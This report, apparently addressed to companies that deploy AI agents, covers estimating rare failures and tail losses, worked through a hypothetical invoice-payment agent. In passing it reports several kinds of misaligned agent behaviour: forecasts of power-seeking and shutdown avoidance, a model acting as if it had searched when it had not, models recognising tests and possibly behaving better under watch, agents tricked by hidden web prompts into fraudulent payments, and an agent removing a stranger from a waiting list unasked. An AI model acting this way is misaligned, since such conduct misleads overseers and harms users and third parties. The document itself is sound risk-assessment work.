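| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

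A developer who ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the line predicts that 100,000 queries will include one with a 1 in 60 chance of failure.

For misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, and for one measure up to 500,000 by reusing queries. For comparison with their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The table gives average errors as multiples, so 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

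| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 | 320 |

72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some very large misses must account for much of the average error of 50. Overestimating risk is the better error in a safety test, and the line underestimated the riskiest query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

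The misuse experiments mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence for each substance, because that takes little compute. A model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the riskiest query's probability would exceed 50%. This trial is the most relevant to deployers because it requires only the model's answers.

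Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as a model seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and had it answer multiple-choice questions. The forecasts for individual questions differed from the highest probability by 5 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is very different from taking an action through a tool.

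### When the test set lacks a kind of case

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the live ones. Even when they do, a small sample can miss a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts that WildChat, a public dataset, marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

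They also tried the forecast on a very simple multi-step agent, which had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. A test set of 96 grids would usually contain none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 would contain about three. Similarly, if 1 invoice in 1,000 is a credit note in a foreign currency, a random test of 500 invoices has a 61% chance of including none, even though the agent will process about 24 such notes in a year.

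Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model until its rare failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 on the grids and about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. A gentler version of the retraining reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Few deployers can retrain a model, and those who can would need many realistic cases to train on.

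### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely, then sample answers from it. They give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of answers sampled, estimates how often the real model gives harmful answers.

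Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the real model and a 1 in 10 chance under the unsafe one. Each harmful sample then gets a weight of 1/1,000. About 50 out of 500 samples from the unsafe model will be harmful, so the estimate for the real model is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

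On 313 harmful questions and five safety-trained models, this method generally matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Rewording a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. The paraphrases were ordinary and used no tricks to defeat the model's training.

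Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the chance that at least one query in a batch from the other 70% would exceed a given level of risk. The predictions were close. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same question were probably in both groups. A deployer's new queries may differ from its old ones much more than these two groups differed from each other.

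To make their unsafe version, Reichherzer and colleagues compare the model before and after safety training, then push the trained model back in the opposite direction until failures are common. They use about 1,000 labelled samples to measure the failure rate at that point and how fast it is changing, then extrapolate back to the trained model. They tested this on Qwen3-8B, with failures such as code that compares passwords insecurely. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

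They also found that importance sampling can seriously underestimate the failure rate if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of failure that the real model produces, because the weights can't correct for this shortage. One such estimate was more than 70 times too low. They could see this only because they had counted the real failures separately, which a deployer would not have done.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rarest events so far, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. The researchers were concerned about agents that might, for example, delete a live database. But most of the events they tested were of the form "this word appears somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), and their largest model was small, at 2.6 billion parameters. These events are useful for checking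 the mathematics because the researchers could calculate the true probabilities. They are much less useful for judging an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, where both the harmful event and the ways to reach it are harder to define.

### Live use is different from a test

The most direct evidence on whether tests predict live failures comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates.

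The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many.

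Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test and live environments, not from changes in what users asked. This is a problem for tests of agents, because an agent's environment is much more complicated than a chat window. To reproduce that environment, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. When the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, another model could no longer tell simulated work from real work. A company could similarly simulate a bank for the invoice agent, including the real bank's delays and error messages.

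Realism also matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A GPT-5.2 detector classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. These results show that models can recognise most tests when asked, but not that they always act on that recognition. If a model does behave better when it suspects a test, more tests of the same sort won't reveal how it behaves otherwise.

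A failure rate averaged over ordinary invoices is almost useless for predicting how often an agent will fail when an attacker chooses the invoice. The attacker will try different wordings, find one that works and keep using it. A wording that works 19% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt like this. A company can hire people to attack the agent and learn from every success, but if they fail to break in, that doesn't put an upper limit on how often a more skilled attacker would succeed.

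### A failure rate is not a loss

These methods estimate how often a failure happens, but not how much it costs. If the 72 false payments that a clean test can't rule out are overpayments of $20, they cost $1,440 a year. If the cap fails, one of them could cost $5 million. *ANI-Gamut* sensibly records the size of any damage separately from its frequency, but a test in which no damage occurs provides no data on its size.

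Tests help least with the rare losses that make up most of the expected loss, such as the invoice agent's $5 million loss, which has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. If any of the year's 24,000 payments can start that loss, its rate is 1 in 12 million payments. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take 36 million clean runs. Even OpenAI's replays don't reach that scale, since Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Reducing the amount of money the agent can access is far easier than proving that it will almost never cause such a loss.

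### What a deployer can do without the model's internals

Importance sampling, as Angell's and Reichherzer's teams use it, requires the model's weights or its full word probabilities, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have. But a deployer can apply some of the same logic to the model's inputs by testing dangerous kinds of cases far more often than they occur in use.

Suppose 1% of invoices, or 240 a year, contain a request to change a supplier's bank details. A random test of 1,000 invoices would include about 10 of these. If the agent handles all 10 correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate is 26%, or 62 failures a year on this kind of invoice alone. If the company instead tests 1,000 different requests to change bank details and the agent handles them all correctly, the limit falls to 0.3%, or less than one failure a year. The company still has to test the other 99% of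 invoices separately and weight each result by how common that kind of invoice is. This method covers only the kinds of case that somebody has thought of.

The company can also try Jones's method using only the agent's actions. It would run each of 1,000 past invoices 100 times in a copy of the payment system and count the failures for each. To save money, it could stop early on invoices that look safe. If the agent fails at least once on ten or more invoices, the company can fit the line to the ten worst. Otherwise, it can run more repetitions or fall back on the rule of three. Williams and colleagues' replays need only old cases and a grader, so they suit a company that wants to check a new model version before switching to it. When the researchers replayed old public conversations from WildChat instead of OpenAI's own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so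 a company without its own records could start with someone else's.

Live payments count as evidence too. After three months and 6,000 payments without a failure, the upper limit on failures is 12 a year, provided the agent and its work haven't changed and someone would have noticed a false payment.

Logs are especially useful when a deployer wants to tighten a safeguard. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) shows how to work out what a stricter check would have done in past runs. If the check would have let everything through, the recorded outcome is unchanged. If it would have stopped the run, the deployer counts only the harm that occurred before the stop. If it would have refused one action and let the agent try something else, the log doesn't record what the agent would have done next, so the deployer has to restore a saved copy of the system at that point and run the agent again.

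In experiments with an agent in an isolated computer environment, 7,200 logged runs were not enough to decide whether to approve either of two checks that allowed retries. Rerunning only the blocked cases led to the same decisions as live tests and used about half as many agent calls. The predictions were wrong when the agent had been told about the new check, and when tests began with a clean workspace but live runs shared one.

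If the log didn't show when harm occurred in each run, the upper limit on harm for one kind of check was up to 2.5 times as high, because nobody could tell whether the check would have come too late. For the invoice agent, the company would need to log the time of every payment and every change to a supplier's record, and save copies of the system from just before the riskier actions. It has to start before launch because it can't recover those details afterwards.

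## A procedure for deployers, worked through on one agent

The eight-step procedure below is a proposal; no agreed standard exists. There is some evidence for most of the steps, but nobody has tested them together. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Deployers have even less guidance.

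This example uses the invoice agent and covers only money wrongly paid out in the year's largest incident. An incident is all the wrong payments that come from one cause. The probabilities are made up. They replace this agent's rough loss table, which gave a 3% chance of losing more than $20,000 in a year.

### 1. State the decision, the period and the number of agents

The company writes down what it is deciding: whether one invoice agent should keep its current access for the next 12 months, and what limits and insurance it needs.

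A year suits this decision because insurance usually renews yearly and the agent will probably change within that time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, used five years so that they could extrapolate from current trends but also allow for sudden jumps in what AI can do. Five years is sensible for risks to society, but few companies will still have the same agent by then.

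If the company had twelve such agents, each with its own $5 million account, one faulty update could put $60 million at risk. Each agent's form should therefore list any other agents that share its model, payment tool or credentials.

### 2. Work out the reachable loss from permissions

The deployer goes through every credential and tool the agent holds and works out the most the agent could do with each one before somebody stopped it. The evidence for this step comes from incidents such as the one at PocketOS, where a token for managing web domains could also delete the database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also say that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

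Suppose the invoice agent can also edit supplier records and send company email.

| Access | What could happen | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment account | The agent pays out the whole balance | $5 million, plus any refills |
| Supplier records | Genuine payments go to a thief, or bank details leak | Part of the $5 million for payments; no clear limit for a leak |
| Company email | A colleague believes a false request and pays from another account | Whatever that colleague can pay |

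The email row is easy to miss because the agent doesn't make the payment itself. Companies often have different people approve a supplier, approve an invoice and release the money, so that no one person can steal much. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving an AI access to email, procurement and payments can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity".

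Somebody also has to test the limits, for example by trying to send a payment of $20,001 and checking whether the agent can raise its own cap. The agencies add that some systems check permissions only at start-up, so an agent may keep access that the company thinks it has withdrawn. The tester should withdraw a permission while the agent is running and check whether the agent can still use it.

The example's $5 million ceiling holds only if somebody checks recent payments before each refill, and it leaves out payments from other accounts.

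### 3. Name what must not happen and search backwards

Next, the company lists outcomes it can't accept and looks for how they could happen, as in a reverse stress test. For the invoice agent, the unacceptable outcomes might be losing more than $2 million, leaving suppliers unpaid for a month, and letting a thief get the suppliers' bank details.

Engineers have long used fault trees for this. They start with the outcome and join its causes with "and" where all of them are necessary, or "or" where any one is enough. A loss of more than $2 million happens only if the agent sends wrong payments *and* nobody can stop them in time. The wrong payments could come from stolen credentials, *or* a hidden instruction in an invoice, *or* a software fault that sends last month's payments again. People might not stop them because the alerts don't work, *or* the person who receives the alerts is away, *or*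 a thief has switched the alerts off.

The repeated batch is worth adding because it involves no attacker and no false invoice. Every payment is below the cap and goes to a real supplier, but a month's payments total $12 million, so repeating the batch would empty the account. The company would probably recover much of the money, but perhaps not in time to pay wages.

A thief with administrator access appears on both sides of the "and", so whoever draws the tree should check for such repeats before multiplying probabilities. They should also ask which faults could affect the company's other agents on the same day.

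Attackers could realistically cause the worst case. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes two campaigns in which hidden instructions on websites led agents to make unauthorised payments. A person who approves payments can be fooled too. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* explains that criminals can add a crease to a fake invoice to make it look like a photocopy, and clone an executive's voice from a few seconds of audio.

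Working backwards has expert support but little experimental evidence. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework for AI that traces risks both backwards from harms and forwards from the system's features. The six agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers in how people, software and safeguards interact, as well as in faulty parts. Most small companies would struggle to do a full analysis, but they can draw a fault tree on one sheet of paper.

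### 4. Ask several people for the chance of passing fixed levels

The company chooses a few loss levels and asks several people to estimate separately the chance that the year's largest incident will exceed each one. The levels here are $20,000, $200,000 and $2 million. The lowest is the worst case that the manager first named, and the highest is a large part of the reachable loss.

Asking about *exceeding* a level avoids gaps between categories. In the survey of 272 experts, "severe" financial losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss was in neither.

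Small percentages are hard to think about, so the question can use counts: "If 1,000 companies like ours ran this agent for a year, how many would lose more than $2 million in one incident?" Each person answers privately, then again after a discussion, and the company averages the second answers. Suppose they are as follows.

| | More than $20,000 | More than $200,000 | More than $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
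| Agent's manager | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Accounts clerk | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |
| IT security officer | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Outside accountant | 20% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Average | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

This is a shortened version of the IDEA protocol. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* compares IDEA with four other protocols for healthcare decisions, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it for AI risks.

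Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people in eight groups predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' averages almost always beat individuals, and the discussion and second round improved the answers further. The researchers also cite evidence that, in many fields, experience and reputation don't show who will estimate well, which is a good reason to include the accounts clerk. But the groups predicted fairly ordinary quantities, so the study doesn't show that groups are good at judging a 1-in-125 loss.

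The evidence for covering the whole range is mixed. In one experiment in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, people's 90% ranges for a future temperature contained the right answer 74% of the time, while ranges built from the probabilities they gave for every interval contained it 88% of the time. In another experiment, the figures were 29% and 74%.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, expected to confirm this but mostly found the opposite. In ten studies, people predicted sports results or other people's preferences, and filling in a full distribution usually made them more confident in their best guess. Hu and Simmons suspect that the earlier improvement came partly from people feeling obliged to put something in every box. They measured confidence in a best guess, which this procedure doesn't ask for, so their results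 don't rule out the step, but they do suggest that a completed form could make a manager too sure that nothing will go wrong.

Experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). It is therefore better not to open the meeting with the story of PocketOS.

#### Adding up the layers

The company can now put limits on its expected loss without fitting a curve. It loses the 50,001st dollar only if the loss exceeds $50,000, so that dollar adds $1 times the chance of exceeding $50,000 to the expected loss. Nobody estimated that chance, but it must lie between the 20% for $20,000 and the 4% for $200,000. The same is true of each of the 180,000 dollars between those levels, so together they add between $7,200 and $36,000.

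| Part of the loss | Chance of losing each dollar in it | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First $20,000 | 20% to 100% | $4,000 to $20,000 |
| $20,000 to $200,000 | 4% to 20% | $7,200 to $36,000 |
| $200,000 to $2 million | 0.8% to 4% | $14,400 to $72,000 |
| $2 million to $5 million | 0% to 0.8% | $0 to $24,000 |
| Total | | $25,600 to $152,000 |

The layers above $20,000 add up to between $21,600 and $132,000. Their share of the total ranges from 52% ($21,600 of $41,600), when they are at their lowest and the first layer is at its highest, to 97% ($132,000 of $136,000) in the opposite case.

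If the four people's averages are right, at least half of the expected loss, and possibly nearly all of it, lies above the $20,000 that the manager first named. This counts only the part of each loss above $20,000. The share would be larger if we counted the whole of every loss that exceeds $20,000.

### 5. Ask how bad it gets beyond the top level

The same people then estimate the average loss when the loss exceeds $2 million. This average, called the expected shortfall, shows whether losses above the top level tend to be close to $2 million or much larger.

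Suppose they say that losses above $2 million average $4 million. The top layer then adds 0.8% of the $2 million excess, or $16,000, to the expected loss, and the share of expected loss above $20,000 is between 65% and 97%. A $2 million insurance policy would leave an average of about $2 million unpaid when a loss exceeds it.

People may well find this question hard, but the answer has to be between $2 million and $5 million, which limits how wrong it can be. As a rough check, each tenfold increase in the loss divides its chance by five in the averages, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7. A Pareto tail with that index and a $5 million ceiling would give an average loss of about $4.1 million beyond the top level. People's answer to this question is consistent with their other answers, though all of them could be wrong.

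### 6. Record what was left out and why

The record should distinguish outcomes that seem too unlikely, harms of another kind, and risks that nobody knows how to estimate. It should give a rough probability for the first group.

For the invoice agent, the record would include payments that a colleague makes from another account after a false email, leaked bank details, and late payments to suppliers. It would also include small errors, which the example leaves out because it counts only the largest incident.

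Small errors can add up to a large sum. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports one vendor's finding that $1 in every $48 of its customers' payments involved an error that its product stopped. Duplicate invoices or payments made up about half of the affected value. At that rate, the invoice agent's $144 million a year would include $3 million of errors. The vendor has an interest in reporting a high figure, and companies can often recover duplicate payments, but the exclusion clearly needs a line in the record.

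The evidence for this step comes from disasters such as those at Fukushima and in Texas, where the official worst case left out figures that indicated a larger loss.

### 7. Tie each level to a decision

A probability that changes nothing is not worth collecting, so each level needs a decision and a person responsible for it.

| Level | Decision for the invoice agent | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
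| More than $20,000 | Set aside money in the budget, and hold payments to new bank accounts for a day | Accounts manager |
| More than $200,000 | Have a person approve changes to supplier records, and keep a backup that the agent can't edit | Accounts manager |
| More than $2 million | Set a daily limit at the bank, and buy insurance for what remains | Finance director |
| Up to $5 million | Keep less in the account, and check payments before each refill | Finance director |

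The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. They also say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The company should assume it will bear the loss unless its bank or insurer has agreed otherwise in writing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an agent can't be responsible for anything under American law. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for people whose agents make financial mistakes "murky".

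#### What a daily payment limit does

The agent normally pays out about $600,000 a day. Suppose the bank caps payments at $700,000 a day, and someone reviews the payments each morning before the next day's limit becomes available. One incident can then cost at most $700,000.

| Part of the loss | Expected loss without the limit | Expected loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First $20,000 | $4,000 to $20,000 | $4,000 to $20,000 |
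| $20,000 to $200,000 | $7,200 to $36,000 | $7,200 to $36,000 |
| $200,000 to $700,000 | $4,000 to $20,000 | $4,000 to $20,000 |
| $700,000 to $2 million | $10,400 to $52,000 | $0 |
| $2 million to $5 million | $0 to $24,000 | $0 |
| Total | $25,600 to $152,000 | $15,200 to $76,000 |

The limit doesn't make incidents rarer, so the first three rows stay the same. It saves between $10,400 and $76,000 a year on average. It also removes the largest losses, which is more important for a company that couldn't survive losing $5 million.

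The two zeros are too optimistic, because the limit or the morning review could fail. If either failed in a tenth of the incidents that would otherwise pass $700,000, that would add back about $1,000 to $7,600 a year.

If the bank resets the $700,000 limit every day but nobody reviews payments over the weekend, a thief who starts on Friday can take $2.1 million before Monday. The company could ask the bank to block weekend payments. It also needs a rule for raising the limit on days when genuine payments exceed it, since a thief could ask for an increase too. The agent shouldn't be able to make that request.

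#### Harms that the limit doesn't cover

A limit on payments does not prevent leaked bank details, altered contracts or emails that persuade a colleague to pay, and it could make late payments slightly more common. A company that sees the lower total in the table might become less careful about all of these problems, so the record from step 6 should stay next to the table.

Some harms fall on people who never dealt with the deployer, and these harms don't appear in its accounts. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. The removal cost the user nothing, so no spending limit would have prevented it.

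### 8. Set triggers for doing it again

The company should repeat the exercise when the agent gets a new tool, a higher limit or a new model, when the company adds another agent that uses the same systems, after any incident or near miss, and otherwise once a year. This is because past losses stop being a guide when the agent changes. The six agencies similarly recommend giving an agent more access in stages and removing some of it after failures.

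A year without incidents is a poor reason to relax the limits. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's probability as a degree of belief and update it as data arrives. Suppose the company treats its 20% estimate as equivalent to one loss above $20,000 in five years. Another year without one lowers the estimate to one in six, or about 17%. If the company treats its 0.8% estimate as one loss in 125 years, a clean year lowers it only to one in 126, or 0.79%.

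### Speculation and tiny probabilities

American officials dropped their worst-case rule partly because people could always add another misfortune to a scenario. That is less of a problem here, because the agent's access limits the possible harm, whatever details the team adds. The team can stop adding routes to that harm once new ones no longer lead it to change a permission, a limit, a backup or an insurance policy.

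The ceiling also keeps tiny probabilities from dominating the decision. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $5 million adds only $50 a year to the expected loss. The 0.8% chance of losing more than $2 million matters much more, but it isn't tiny, and the company can check whether its decision would change if the true probability were ten times lower.

This answer doesn't work for harms without a clear ceiling, such as deaths from an agent that controls machinery. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed, enormous loss can justify almost anything. Limiting what the agent can do, or not deploying it, is better than relying on that calculation.

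### Cost and false precision

Structured elicitation can be expensive, especially when experts have to travel. Hemming and colleagues kept costs down by using a questionnaire and a teleconference. The whole procedure might take two days of staff time for one agent, though this is a guess. Most of that time would probably go to checking what the agent can access, which the company should know anyway.

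Very small companies can skip the probabilities at first. The owner of a shop with one agent may have nobody else to ask for an estimate. The owner will also gain more from moving money out of the agent's account than from deciding whether a disaster has a 1% or a 2% chance.

The objection about false precision is stronger. The four answers ranged from 0.1% to 2%, a factor of 20, so an average of 0.8% looks more exact than it is. The company should keep all four answers and see whether they lead to different decisions.

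In the example, the manager's and the security officer's estimates lead to different decisions. If the morning review costs $20,000 a year, the manager's figures imply that the daily limit saves only $1,300 to $16,000 on average, which doesn't cover the review. The security officer's figures imply a saving of $26,000 to $164,000, which does. They need to find out why they disagree, because calculating the average more precisely won't settle it. The manager may be relying on an alert that nobody has tested.

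### Written records and lawsuits

Some companies will worry that a plaintiff's lawyer could use the form against them. The worry is reasonable, at least in the United States. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes lawyers' role in keeping information about cyber incidents confidential. According to a passage quoted in FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed "significant or glaring vulnerabilities".

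Juries may also punish a company for having done the analysis. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) presented car accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service, who awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. The paper notes that real juries, too, appear to penalise companies that analysed a risk and then decided against a safety improvement. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, also by Viscusi, found that jurors made more errors than judges, and that jurors' errors were particularly large for unlikely accidents with large losses, the kind this procedure covers.

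These cases involved injured people, whereas a company that loses its own money may have nobody to sue it. The legal risk is greater if bank details leak or strangers are harmed, and probably greatest if the form shows that the company considered a cheap safeguard and rejected it.

A deployer can take legal advice before it starts, keep the record factual, and write down each risk and what it did about it. These steps won't remove the legal exposure, but a company that writes nothing down still has the risks, and its staff will find them harder to deal with.

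### A short form

A small deployer can copy the left-hand column and replace the answers in the right-hand column, which describe the invoice agent before it had a daily limit.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What are we deciding, for how long and for how many agents? | Access, limits and insurance for one agent for 12 months |
| What is the most it could lose with the access it has, and who tested the limits? | $5 million if we check before refilling; IT tried a $20,001 payment and the system refused it |
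| What must not happen, and what could cause it? | Losing over $2 million: stolen credentials, hidden instructions, a repeated batch, a mistyped cap |
| Which faults could also hit our other agents or safeguards? | A bad model update; a thief with administrator access |
| In how many of 1,000 such years would one incident cost more than each level? | $20,000: 200. $200,000: 40. $2 million: 8 (answers ranged from 1 to 20) |
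| If it passes the top level, what would it cost on average? | $4 million |
| What have we left out, and why? | Leaked bank details and false emails (not estimated); small errors (counted elsewhere) |
| What will we do about each level, and who will do it? | Daily bank limit by Friday: finance director |
| When will we do this again? | New tool, model or limit; any incident; otherwise next December |

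If a deployer has time for only part of the form, the questions about access and what to do are the most useful, because neither depends on judging small probabilities.

### When one scenario is enough

One scenario is enough if the company could easily absorb the reachable loss and the agent can't seriously harm anyone else. If the invoice agent's account never held more than $25,000 and only a person could refill it, "one false $20,000 invoice" would describe nearly everything the agent could lose in one incident. The company would still need to check what the agent could do with email and supplier records.

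A single scenario also works for a drill, where staff need a definite event to practise on, and for any decision that would be the same at every level of loss. The company needs four people's probabilities, or something like them, to choose between a $2 million and a $5 million insurance policy, but not to justify a rule it has already decided on, such as having a person approve every change to a supplier's bank details.
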